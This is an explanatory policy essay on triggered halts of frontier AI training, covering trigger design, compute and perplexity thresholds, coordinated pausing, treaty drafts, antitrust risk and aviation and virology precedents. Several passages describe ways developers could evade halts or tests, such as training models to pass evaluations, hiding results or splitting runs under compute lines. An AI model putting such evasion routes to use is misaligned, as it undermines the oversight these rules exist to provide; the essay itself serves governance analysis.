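# Triggered halts on frontier AI training: scope, timing and safety margins

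## What a triggered halt is and what must be decided

A triggered halt stops the training of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, when a condition agreed in advance is met. Until then, training goes on as usual. The condition, called the trigger, could be a test result showing that a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, or a sign that a model can improve its successors without human help. A government can write a triggered halt into a statute, several governments can put one into a treaty, and a company can impose one on itself.

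Drafters of a triggered-halt rule must decide what triggers the halt, who must stop, what they must stop doing, and what allows them to start again. People tend to use "pause" for all of this and for several other measures, so the differences need to be made clear.

A standing compute cap is always in force and limits the computation that may go into a training run. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Most of these thresholds mark where regulation begins, but one drafter, Bilge, would also prohibit runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP outright. A developer knows before training starts whether its run complies, and an inspector can check by counting chips and hours. The drawback is that the cap takes no account of what the model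 can do. Capability tends to rise with training compute, but that is an observed regularity, and some researchers distrust compute as a stand-in for risk.

An unconditional moratorium starts on a set date and does not depend on a finding about any model. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of this kind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, with no trigger and no condition for lifting the ban. Casar promoted the bill again at the end of November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

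Some designs mix the types. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold opens a model to audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes may then pause development if it judges the risks unacceptable. That pause is a triggered halt because it depends on a finding about risk, not just the amount of compute. A plain delay is different. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

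### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually track progress by pretraining loss, also reported as perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described everything after pretraining as ways of drawing out abilities the model already gained in that stage.

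Post-training follows and consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, some process scores the attempts, and the developer shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). None of this shows up in the pretraining loss. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, also raises capability drastically without changing perplexity. A trigger based only on pretraining measurements would therefore miss part of what the finished model can do. The two stages are also becoming harder to separate as methods change.

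Internal use comes next, when the developer's own staff and automated agents use the model, often to help build the next one. Release to customers comes last, if at all. A company can use a model internally well before the public sees it, which is why Amodei's outline for legislation, as Lifland quotes it, would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training or internal deployment of a new frontier model.

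During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Checkpoints allow a run to resume after a hardware failure. They also let testers load a partly trained model and see what it can do. Without them, nobody could learn that a run had met a trigger until the run was over.

The size of a run is the number of operations it uses:

total FLOP = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

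A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing about 1.2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, performs roughly 10^25 FLOP in a day. The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model trained with more than that as carrying systemic risk.

Raw FLOP counts lose meaning over time because training methods improve, and effective compute corrects for this. If a new method needs a third of the operations that an older one needed to reach the same capability, then 3 × 10^26 FLOP used with the new method equals 9 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured in the older method's terms. The correction may be large, since a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote that gains in compute efficiency appear to make up a very large part of the current acceleration, in a post that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Treaty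 drafters have tried to keep up by planning revisions to the threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have the parties meet at least once a year to reset it, and other researchers would reset it every couple of months.

### From if-then commitments to the proposals of late 2026

The idea of a triggered halt took its present form in 2023 and 2024 as the if-then commitment. As a Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, if a model has a "tripwire" capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In the primer's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has reached X may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such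 advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing at the first warning signs. The halt is a fallback that a company never needs if its safeguards are ready in time.

Three companies had published policies along these lines by mid-2024. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories and allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards level with its models' capabilities. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put work on hold or add further protocols, and it left the choice of safeguards to case-by-case decisions. All three policies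 also had the weakness that each company promised to stop only its own work. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That retreat shows the difficulty of halting alone, which was also central to the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, signed it. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a halt, and they disagreed about how to use the tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from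 Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

In September Amodei proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, coordinating among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit (September 2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

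Proposals made in November came much closer to a triggered halt. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He builds on perplexity because models can gain important abilities that nobody could have predicted from their perplexity beforehand. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and the company saw transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once its models had passed below 0.8. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A trigger based on named capabilities would miss any that nobody had thought to include. Kaplan replied on 4 December, welcoming the measure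 and publishing Anthropic's own curve, but listing drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who head OpenAI, extended Pachocki's idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on capability that rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

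In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for law instead of an agreement among companies. The fifth of his five principles would have regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he gives no values for them. He rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a conditional one. Lifland is doubtful about conditional halts for now and would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. He thinks that, given the state of risk assessment, contested judgment calls about which models to block are probably unavoidable. He would still give governments the power to make those calls, because the alternative is trusting the companies.

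OpenAI's limits and Amodei's thresholds both apply to the developer whose own model reaches them, so a rival whose model is just below them could continue training.

### What binds developers in December 2026

Very little of this has legal force, and as of 4 December 2026 no government is known to have put a triggered halt on frontier training into effect, alone or with others. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are both binding, but the Act's 10^25 threshold puts duties on a model's developer without stopping the run, and SB 53 obliges large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another, its own scaling policy, "for real". If he is right, a company's stricter promises can fall outside the law that covers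 it.

The rest is voluntary or still a plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators are getting full employee access. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which does not limit training. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted a G20 accord on AI during the British presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for this "Manchester Compact", on human control, openness about risks, independent checking and public benefit. None of them is a halt, although the first includes being able to "step in" when an AI system goes wrong. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its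 own AI statute, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact would need American and Chinese consent, and enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, predicts no substantive step when Britain takes over the presidency in Miami this month.

### A case: day 60 of 90

Suppose that a triggered halt is in force and that three developers are training at similar scale. Developer A has planned a 90-day run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^25 a day. On day 60 testers examine its latest checkpoint and find the capability named in the rule. A has used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and has 3 × 10^26 to go. Developer B works in the same country, developer C abroad. Neither has reported the capability, perhaps because their models lack it and perhaps because nobody has looked. The people who administer the rule now face these decisions:

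1. Whose training stops. The halt could bind A alone, or everyone who builds on A's weights or outputs, or B and C as well. C's government would have to agree to that last version.
2. Which training counts as similar. If B has planned only 4 × 10^26 FLOP but uses a method twice as efficient as A's, B's run is less than half the size of A's by one measure and nearly equal by another.
3. Which activities stop. A's remaining 30 days are the obvious target. A could also post-train the day-60 checkpoint, run small experiments for its next model, or set its agents to work on research, and the halts that developers imposed on themselves in 2026 are the best available evidence of what such stops cover in practice.
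4. How long the capability went unnoticed. If A's testers last looked on day 40, the capability could be almost 20 days old, and A's staff could have been using it without knowing.
5. How to test a model that is still in training, which means deciding how often to test, who does it, and how much effort goes into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.
6. How far below the dangerous level to place the trigger. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes a "buffer" for this purpose, so that the rule takes effect when the tripwire is near. Had the rule named the dangerous level itself, A would already hold a dangerous model on day 60.
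7. What A may do with the day-60 checkpoint. A could delete it, lock it away, hand it to outside researchers or keep using it for safety work.
8. What ends the halt: which evidence is enough, who judges it, and whether A may resume on the same day as B and C.

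## Deciding whose training stops

Once testers find the named capability in developer A's day-60 checkpoint, the rule's administrators must decide how far the halt extends beyond that checkpoint. To help separate the options, the example now includes three other projects. One of A's teams has been turning a copy of A's day-40 checkpoint into a coding agent. A has also let a software company, D, query the day-40 model, and D is training its own product on the answers. On a separate cluster, A is pretraining another large model from scratch.

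| Scope of the halt | Who stops | Who carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The one model | A's 90-day run | A's coding agent, A's other large run, B, C and D |
| The model's lineage | A's 90-day run, the coding agent, D's product | A's other large run, B and C |
| All of A's frontier training | Both of A's large runs and the coding agent | B, C and D |
| Similar models at other developers | Whichever runs at A, B and C count as similar | Runs that count as different, and developers outside the scheme |
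| All training at similar scale worldwide | A, B and C | Smaller runs, probably including D's |

A halt on one model is the easiest to check but also the easiest to escape, since A could carry on from the day-40 copy under another name. A lineage-specific halt closes that route. A lineage includes a model, everything else built from the same base weights, such as later versions, and models trained on its outputs. Descendants are included because they inherit abilities. The coding agent starts with whatever the day-40 model could do, and D's product picks up some of it from the answers. Descent through outputs can be hard to prove. If D had collected the answers without A's permission, A might not know that D's product belonged to the lineage.

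The reason to stop all of A's frontier training is that A may be about to produce the same capability twice. Its other large run shares no weights with the model that met the trigger, but it probably shares data, code and staff. This scope doesn't cover D, whose product is derived from A's model but isn't part of A's training, so a drafter who wants to cover D as well has to write that into the rule. The two widest scopes stop developers whose own models have failed no test, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is justified.

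### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, researchers at a think tank called the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out a rule of this wider kind. Their paper *Coordinated pausing* proposes a five-step scheme.

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, delays any runs it had scheduled, and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that the research itself should stop.
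3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same activities for their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls in place, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may sit higher than the threshold that set off the pause.

In the third step, B stops because of news about A, whatever B's own tests show. Whether B has to stop depends on whether its model counts as similar to A's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria for similarity and leave the choice to later research. On day 60, B could therefore look at its 4 × 10^26 FLOP run, less than half the size of A's, and conclude in good faith that the news did not apply to it.

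How much that matters depends on who decides, and the scheme has four versions. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing, but they publish test results before release, outsiders comment, and public pressure pushes developers to pause. B would judge for itself whether its model was similar. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to use third-party testers, notify one another of failures and stop together, with penalties for breaking it. Each company could instead make its promise separately to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, as a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign, and point out that a company could break the contract and pay the fine.

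In the mutual auditor version, every developer contracts with the same auditor, which tests all their frontier models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when work may resume. B no longer has to trust A's account, and A does not have to talk to B. Alaga and Schuett think this version is close to the best combination of desirability and feasibility. They also allow for several auditors. In that case, the developers would have to agree on what counts as failure across different tests, a company could shop for the most lenient auditor, and a developer that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

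The last version puts the duty into law. A developer whose model fails must stop and notify a regulator, which supervises the investigation and decides when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett want this eventually, because it is the only version in which a democratically accountable body takes part in the decision. For B, their description has the regulator only alerting the other developers and "asking them to also suspend similar activities", but in their overview of the four versions the regulator enforces the coordinated pause too. A statute would have to settle whether B is ordered or asked to stop. It would also not apply to C across the border, whereas C could in principle sign a contract with an auditor.

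Of the 51 specialists Schuett surveyed, 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This result supports stopping that developer, but it provides little evidence on whether others should stop too. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of stopping several developers at once.

### Whose development two treaty drafts would pause

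Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which, if national AI safety institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, the member states should ensure that "its development is paused". "Its" refers to that model, so A's 90-day run would stop. The abstract does not specify whose development the institutes may pause. The provisions do not require B or C to stop because of what testers found at A, and they do not mention A's other run or D.

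B and C would still have to pass the same examination, because every model above the treaty's compute threshold undergoes audits during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Any halt would therefore apply to one model at a time, under a common standard. If B's next audit is six weeks away, B trains for six more weeks, possibly with the capability already present. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only when the institutes determine that it does. It is therefore unclear what should happen to a model when the evidence is mixed.

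The treaty has broader membership. It would ideally cover private and public developers and both civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective. Unlike several rival proposals, it makes no exception for an international research institute. But Scholefield and colleagues note that national institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own territory. C's government would then largely judge C, and everyone else would have to accept the result.

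Under *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an international agency called the ISIA monitors training and can demand checkpoints. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it may pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it judges that work can safely proceed. One bad result at A is therefore enough to stop runs in which the agency has found nothing wrong. The article does not define a class, so the agency could choose every run that uses a particular training method, every run above a certain size, or everything descended from one model.

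This power matters less than it seems because the same article bans training above 10^24 FLOP outright. The pause clause covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which developers must report in advance. Smaller runs need no approval. A's run is 900 times the largest the treaty allows, so none of A, B and C would have started. If all three runs were a thousand times smaller, the clause would apply, and the agency could stop A alone or all three with one order, without a new negotiation with C's government. D's product is probably too small to report, so it would continue.

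The agency would also keep what it learned about declared runs secret unless it found a treaty violation, and meeting a trigger is not a violation. B and C might be ordered to stop without being told what A's model had done. Secrecy would make it harder for anyone to copy A's method, but B would not know what to look for in its own model.

### How much A's result reveals about B and C

The main argument for a wide halt is that rivals at the same scale probably have the capability or soon will. Frontier developers train with broadly similar architectures and amounts of compute, and Alaga and Schuett expect similar capabilities to emerge in similar models. This argument is more convincing for a skill that improves steadily during pretraining, which should appear in B's model at about the same effective compute. If A instilled the skill through months of reinforcement learning on hacking exercises,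 a model that practised something else may lack it, although B could probably add it quickly once it knew it was possible.

If one developer's result can stop everyone, errors spread as well. Suppose that five developers are at the frontier and that each has a 10% chance a year of a false alarm, in which a test shows a capability the model does not have. With separate halts, each developer faces a 10% chance a year of stopping for nothing. If any alarm stops all five, and the errors are independent, the chance is

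1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41.

The same arithmetic favours a wide halt when the danger is real. If all five models have the capability and each developer's tests have a 60% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. A wide halt is therefore a good way to use imperfect tests when missing a capability is much worse than stopping unnecessarily. The gain would be smaller in practice because developers who use the same test tend to make the same mistakes.

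Scope also changes what a company gains by hiding a bad result. If a halt binds only A, A loses its lead by reporting honestly and could keep it by loosening the test or delaying the report. A wide halt delays A but preserves its position. However, B and C then have an interest in A's silence, and all three lose revenue. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may train models to pass the tests, and suggest keeping test questions private and changing them. They also worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. To prevent this, they propose openness about the tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to cooperate to fake a result.

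The competitive argument is strongest against a halt that covers only one country. American developers were still ahead of Chinese developers in autumn 2026, and several of the strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese. Earlier gaps have been short. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model with downloadable weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. If C trails A by four months and A and B stop for three, C will trail by one month when they resume, assuming that C advances at A's old pace. A six-month halt would put C two months ahead.

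Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated this danger. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, American export controls on advanced chips to hold Chinese companies back, and fear of the Communist Party to give those companies less reason to build frontier models. The last of these expectations now looks wrong. Chip controls may still slow C down, but they do not help if the halt is long, and a halt that ends only when safety research has solved a hard problem could last for years.

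Open weights complicate a halt of any scope, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, even if the developer stops serving the model. Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. If C published its model during a worldwide halt, D and many others could continue post-training it with far less compute than the halt covered. Theft would have a similar effect, and Alaga and Schuett think that containing a dangerous model may eventually take security good enough to resist nation states. A halt on all large-scale training gains less time once such a model is in circulation, though it still prevents anyone from building a much larger one.

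These arguments seem to justify treating A and B differently at first. A's failed test is evidence about A's model and its descendants, and it supports an immediate halt to their training and to A's other frontier training. For B, it supports an urgent investigation. B could stop for perhaps two weeks while independent testers ran the test that A had failed, and resume if its model fell well short of the threshold. That would limit the disruption from a false alarm without letting B train while the uncertainty was greatest. The plan's weakness is that C would also have to accept outside testers, and if it refused, B's government could be persuaded to let B continue too.

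### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The version it adopted in February 2026 made this commitment depend on the company having a significant lead over them.

The Anthropic Institute published the company's case against pausing alone in a June essay. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's argument that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that society needs. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If A believes that it handles dangerous models more carefully than B and C, then stopping alone would let developers it trusts less take the lead.

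But B can believe the same about A. Felstead draws on work by Amanda Askell and others, who describe the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each thinks it should defect. Anthropic's new condition raises the same problem. When A and B are level, neither has a significant lead, so under such a policy neither would have to stop, even if both had found the capability. The promise lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The company would presumably judge for itself whether its lead was significant, which makes the condition even harder for outsiders to rely on.

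In the June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It described a credible pause as one in which several well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same conditions. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as evidence that an appeal achieves little without assurance that other labs will also stop. The letter asked every lab to stop for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

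That supports Anthropic's claim that a lone halt would do little to slow the industry. A lone halt would still be useful, though. If A stops on day 60, the one model known to have the capability gets no stronger, and A gains time to secure the weights and warn the government and its competitors. Outsiders could also have held A to an unconditional promise to stop before any agreement existed, whereas they can't hold it to the June offer until somebody builds the verification it requires.

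### Antitrust exposure

Making each company's pause depend on the others' creates a legal problem that a lone pause does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court will not hear the justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be promising one another to hold back new models.

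Antitrust exposure grows as developers commit more firmly to pausing. Notification, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause work, but they also prove that an agreement exists. On Felstead's analysis of Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a pause, voluntary pausing raises little concern because nobody has agreed to anything. A formal pausing agreement risks being held illegal per se. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still suppress another's output. If Congress required developers to stop at stated thresholds, the problem would largely disappear, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

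Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more forgiving where the risk is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. The law firm Holland & Knight observes that wording matters too, since companies that agree to slow capability development together look worse to a court than companies that fund safety research together and set their own timelines.

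On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that by late October the parties were arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate its case and take it to arbitration. The claims are untested, but the suit already shows drafters that plaintiffs can use a public call to stop together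 as evidence.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspected them of trying to shield their market from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who holds that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. That may be true of sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but agreeing on the pace of development is much closer to what the law forbids.

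Specialists disagree about how close an agreement to halt training would come to breaking antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and can be lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Roger Alford, another former official there, sees a risk that companies would be accused of quality-fixing, or agreeing with competitors not to improve their products. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after cooperating on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

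Official guidance is the more likely source of help. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the antitrust experts consulted wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many would welcome guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened the letter programme in July 2026 and withdrew a letter from 1987 less than a month later. A letter also would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

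A can therefore stop on its own, and B can stop because a regulator orders it to. The legal risk arises when they stop because they have promised each other to. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments independently, leave pause plans out of their messages to one another, and have an auditor relay the results. That lowers the risk but removes most of the assurance that would make B willing to stop.

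### An aircraft type and a class of experiments

Governments have had to decide whom a halt covers in other fields, including aviation. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, less than five months after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union's on 12 March and the United States' on 13 March, and within days the entire world fleet of nearly 400 had stopped carrying passengers. The grounding applied to every airline that flew the MAX, including those with perfect safety records, but not to older versions of the 737.

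Regulators could generalize from two aircraft to the whole fleet because the aircraft shared a design, including software that could force the nose down on the reading of one faulty sensor. They acted before establishing the cause, on evidence that the two flights had behaved alike. The shared design makes the MAX a better precedent for a lineage halt than for a worldwide one. A's coding agent was built from the same weights as the model that failed, much as one MAX is built from the same drawings as another. B's model is more like a competing manufacturer's aircraft, such as the Airbus A320neo, which regulators did not ground. The grounding also needed no world authority, because each government could ban the MAX from its own airspace. Governments have no equivalent power over C's training run in another country.

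A halt can instead apply to a whole class of activity. On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Studies of naturally occurring strains could generally continue, and an agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them resume, which suggests that the pause covered more work than the danger required. The pause lasted until December 2017.

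An AI halt in this form would cover every run likely to produce the capability found in A's checkpoint. It would cover B if B's plans resembled A's, even before any test had found the capability in B's model, though B could seek an exemption by showing that the capability was absent. C would be outside the halt, as foreign virologists were in 2014, and so would anyone who did not need the government's money. Frontier developers largely pay for their own training, so to reach B the government would have to attach the halt to something B cannot train without, such as a licence or a supply of chips.

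## Deciding which training counts as similar

The 2014 US virology pause named three viruses, so a funding agency could usually tell from a proposal whether an experiment was covered. Training runs don't fall into named categories like these. If a failed test at developer A is to interrupt developer B's training while testers examine B's model, someone must first decide that B's run is similar enough to A's, and B will probably dispute that decision. The rule therefore needs a measure that an administrator can obtain quickly and that developers cannot easily adjust. Drafters can choose among training compute, pretraining loss, and the finished model's scores on capability tests, and their choice affects which developers have to stop.

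### Training compute

Governments have mostly used compute to decide which training runs to regulate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this choice, arguing that training compute indicates a model's loss, capabilities and risks. It also reports that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Like the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, the order imposed duties on developers but did not halt training.

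Treaty drafters have set one compute threshold for oversight and a higher one for a ban. Bilge's 2023 draft would regulate runs above the first threshold and prohibit those above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much stricter draft agreement. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22, the same thresholds as in Article IV on the book's website. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train an older model. Without that limit, developers could keep improving the far larger models they already have, since reinforcement learning does not require a new pretraining run.

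A ban at 10^24 FLOP avoids the question of similarity, because frontier developers train far above it. A triggered halt lets training continue until a trigger occurs, so it needs a threshold near the frontier, and outsiders have been wrong about where that is. On 4 December Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that many of them used far less. Outside estimates had been much higher. A government that had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP to cover the strongest models of 2026 would have missed most of Anthropic's.

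To keep covering models of the same capability, a drafter also has to lower the line as training methods improve:

line after t years = original line ÷ g^t

where g is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. If g is 3, a line at 10^26 FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The same arithmetic shows how much time a low ban buys. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 10^26 FLOP can do now after a little over four years, unless the ban also slowed the search for better methods.

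A model that used more pretraining compute is sometimes weaker than one that used less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which many people had found disappointing when it came out earlier the same year. A pretraining compute threshold set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely assume that scaling up pretraining is the path to more advanced capabilities, while companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. In this approach, a model spends more computation on answering a question, and that computation does not count towards a training total.

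A developer who wants to stay under a compute line can split one run in two and call the second part a new model. It can also train a small model on a large one's answers, as D does, or start from a base model that someone else paid for and spend its own money on reinforcement learning. Counting all the compute used to train a model's ancestors addresses split runs and borrowed base models. It is harder to say how much of a large model's compute should count toward a small model trained on its answers.

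### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 starts from what the computation achieved. Pretraining loss is an average over text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the log-perplexity that OpenAI published is the loss itself. GPT-3.5's loss is about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, this means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A loss of 0.70, near where Pachocki expects the next surprises, corresponds to about 50%.

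Pachocki matched points on this scale to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, and a series of groundbreaking results followed. Pachocki wants developers to reach a milestone before they cross the first of his common limits, such as finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' chains of thought. Further limits would follow, but he did not give a value for the first one.

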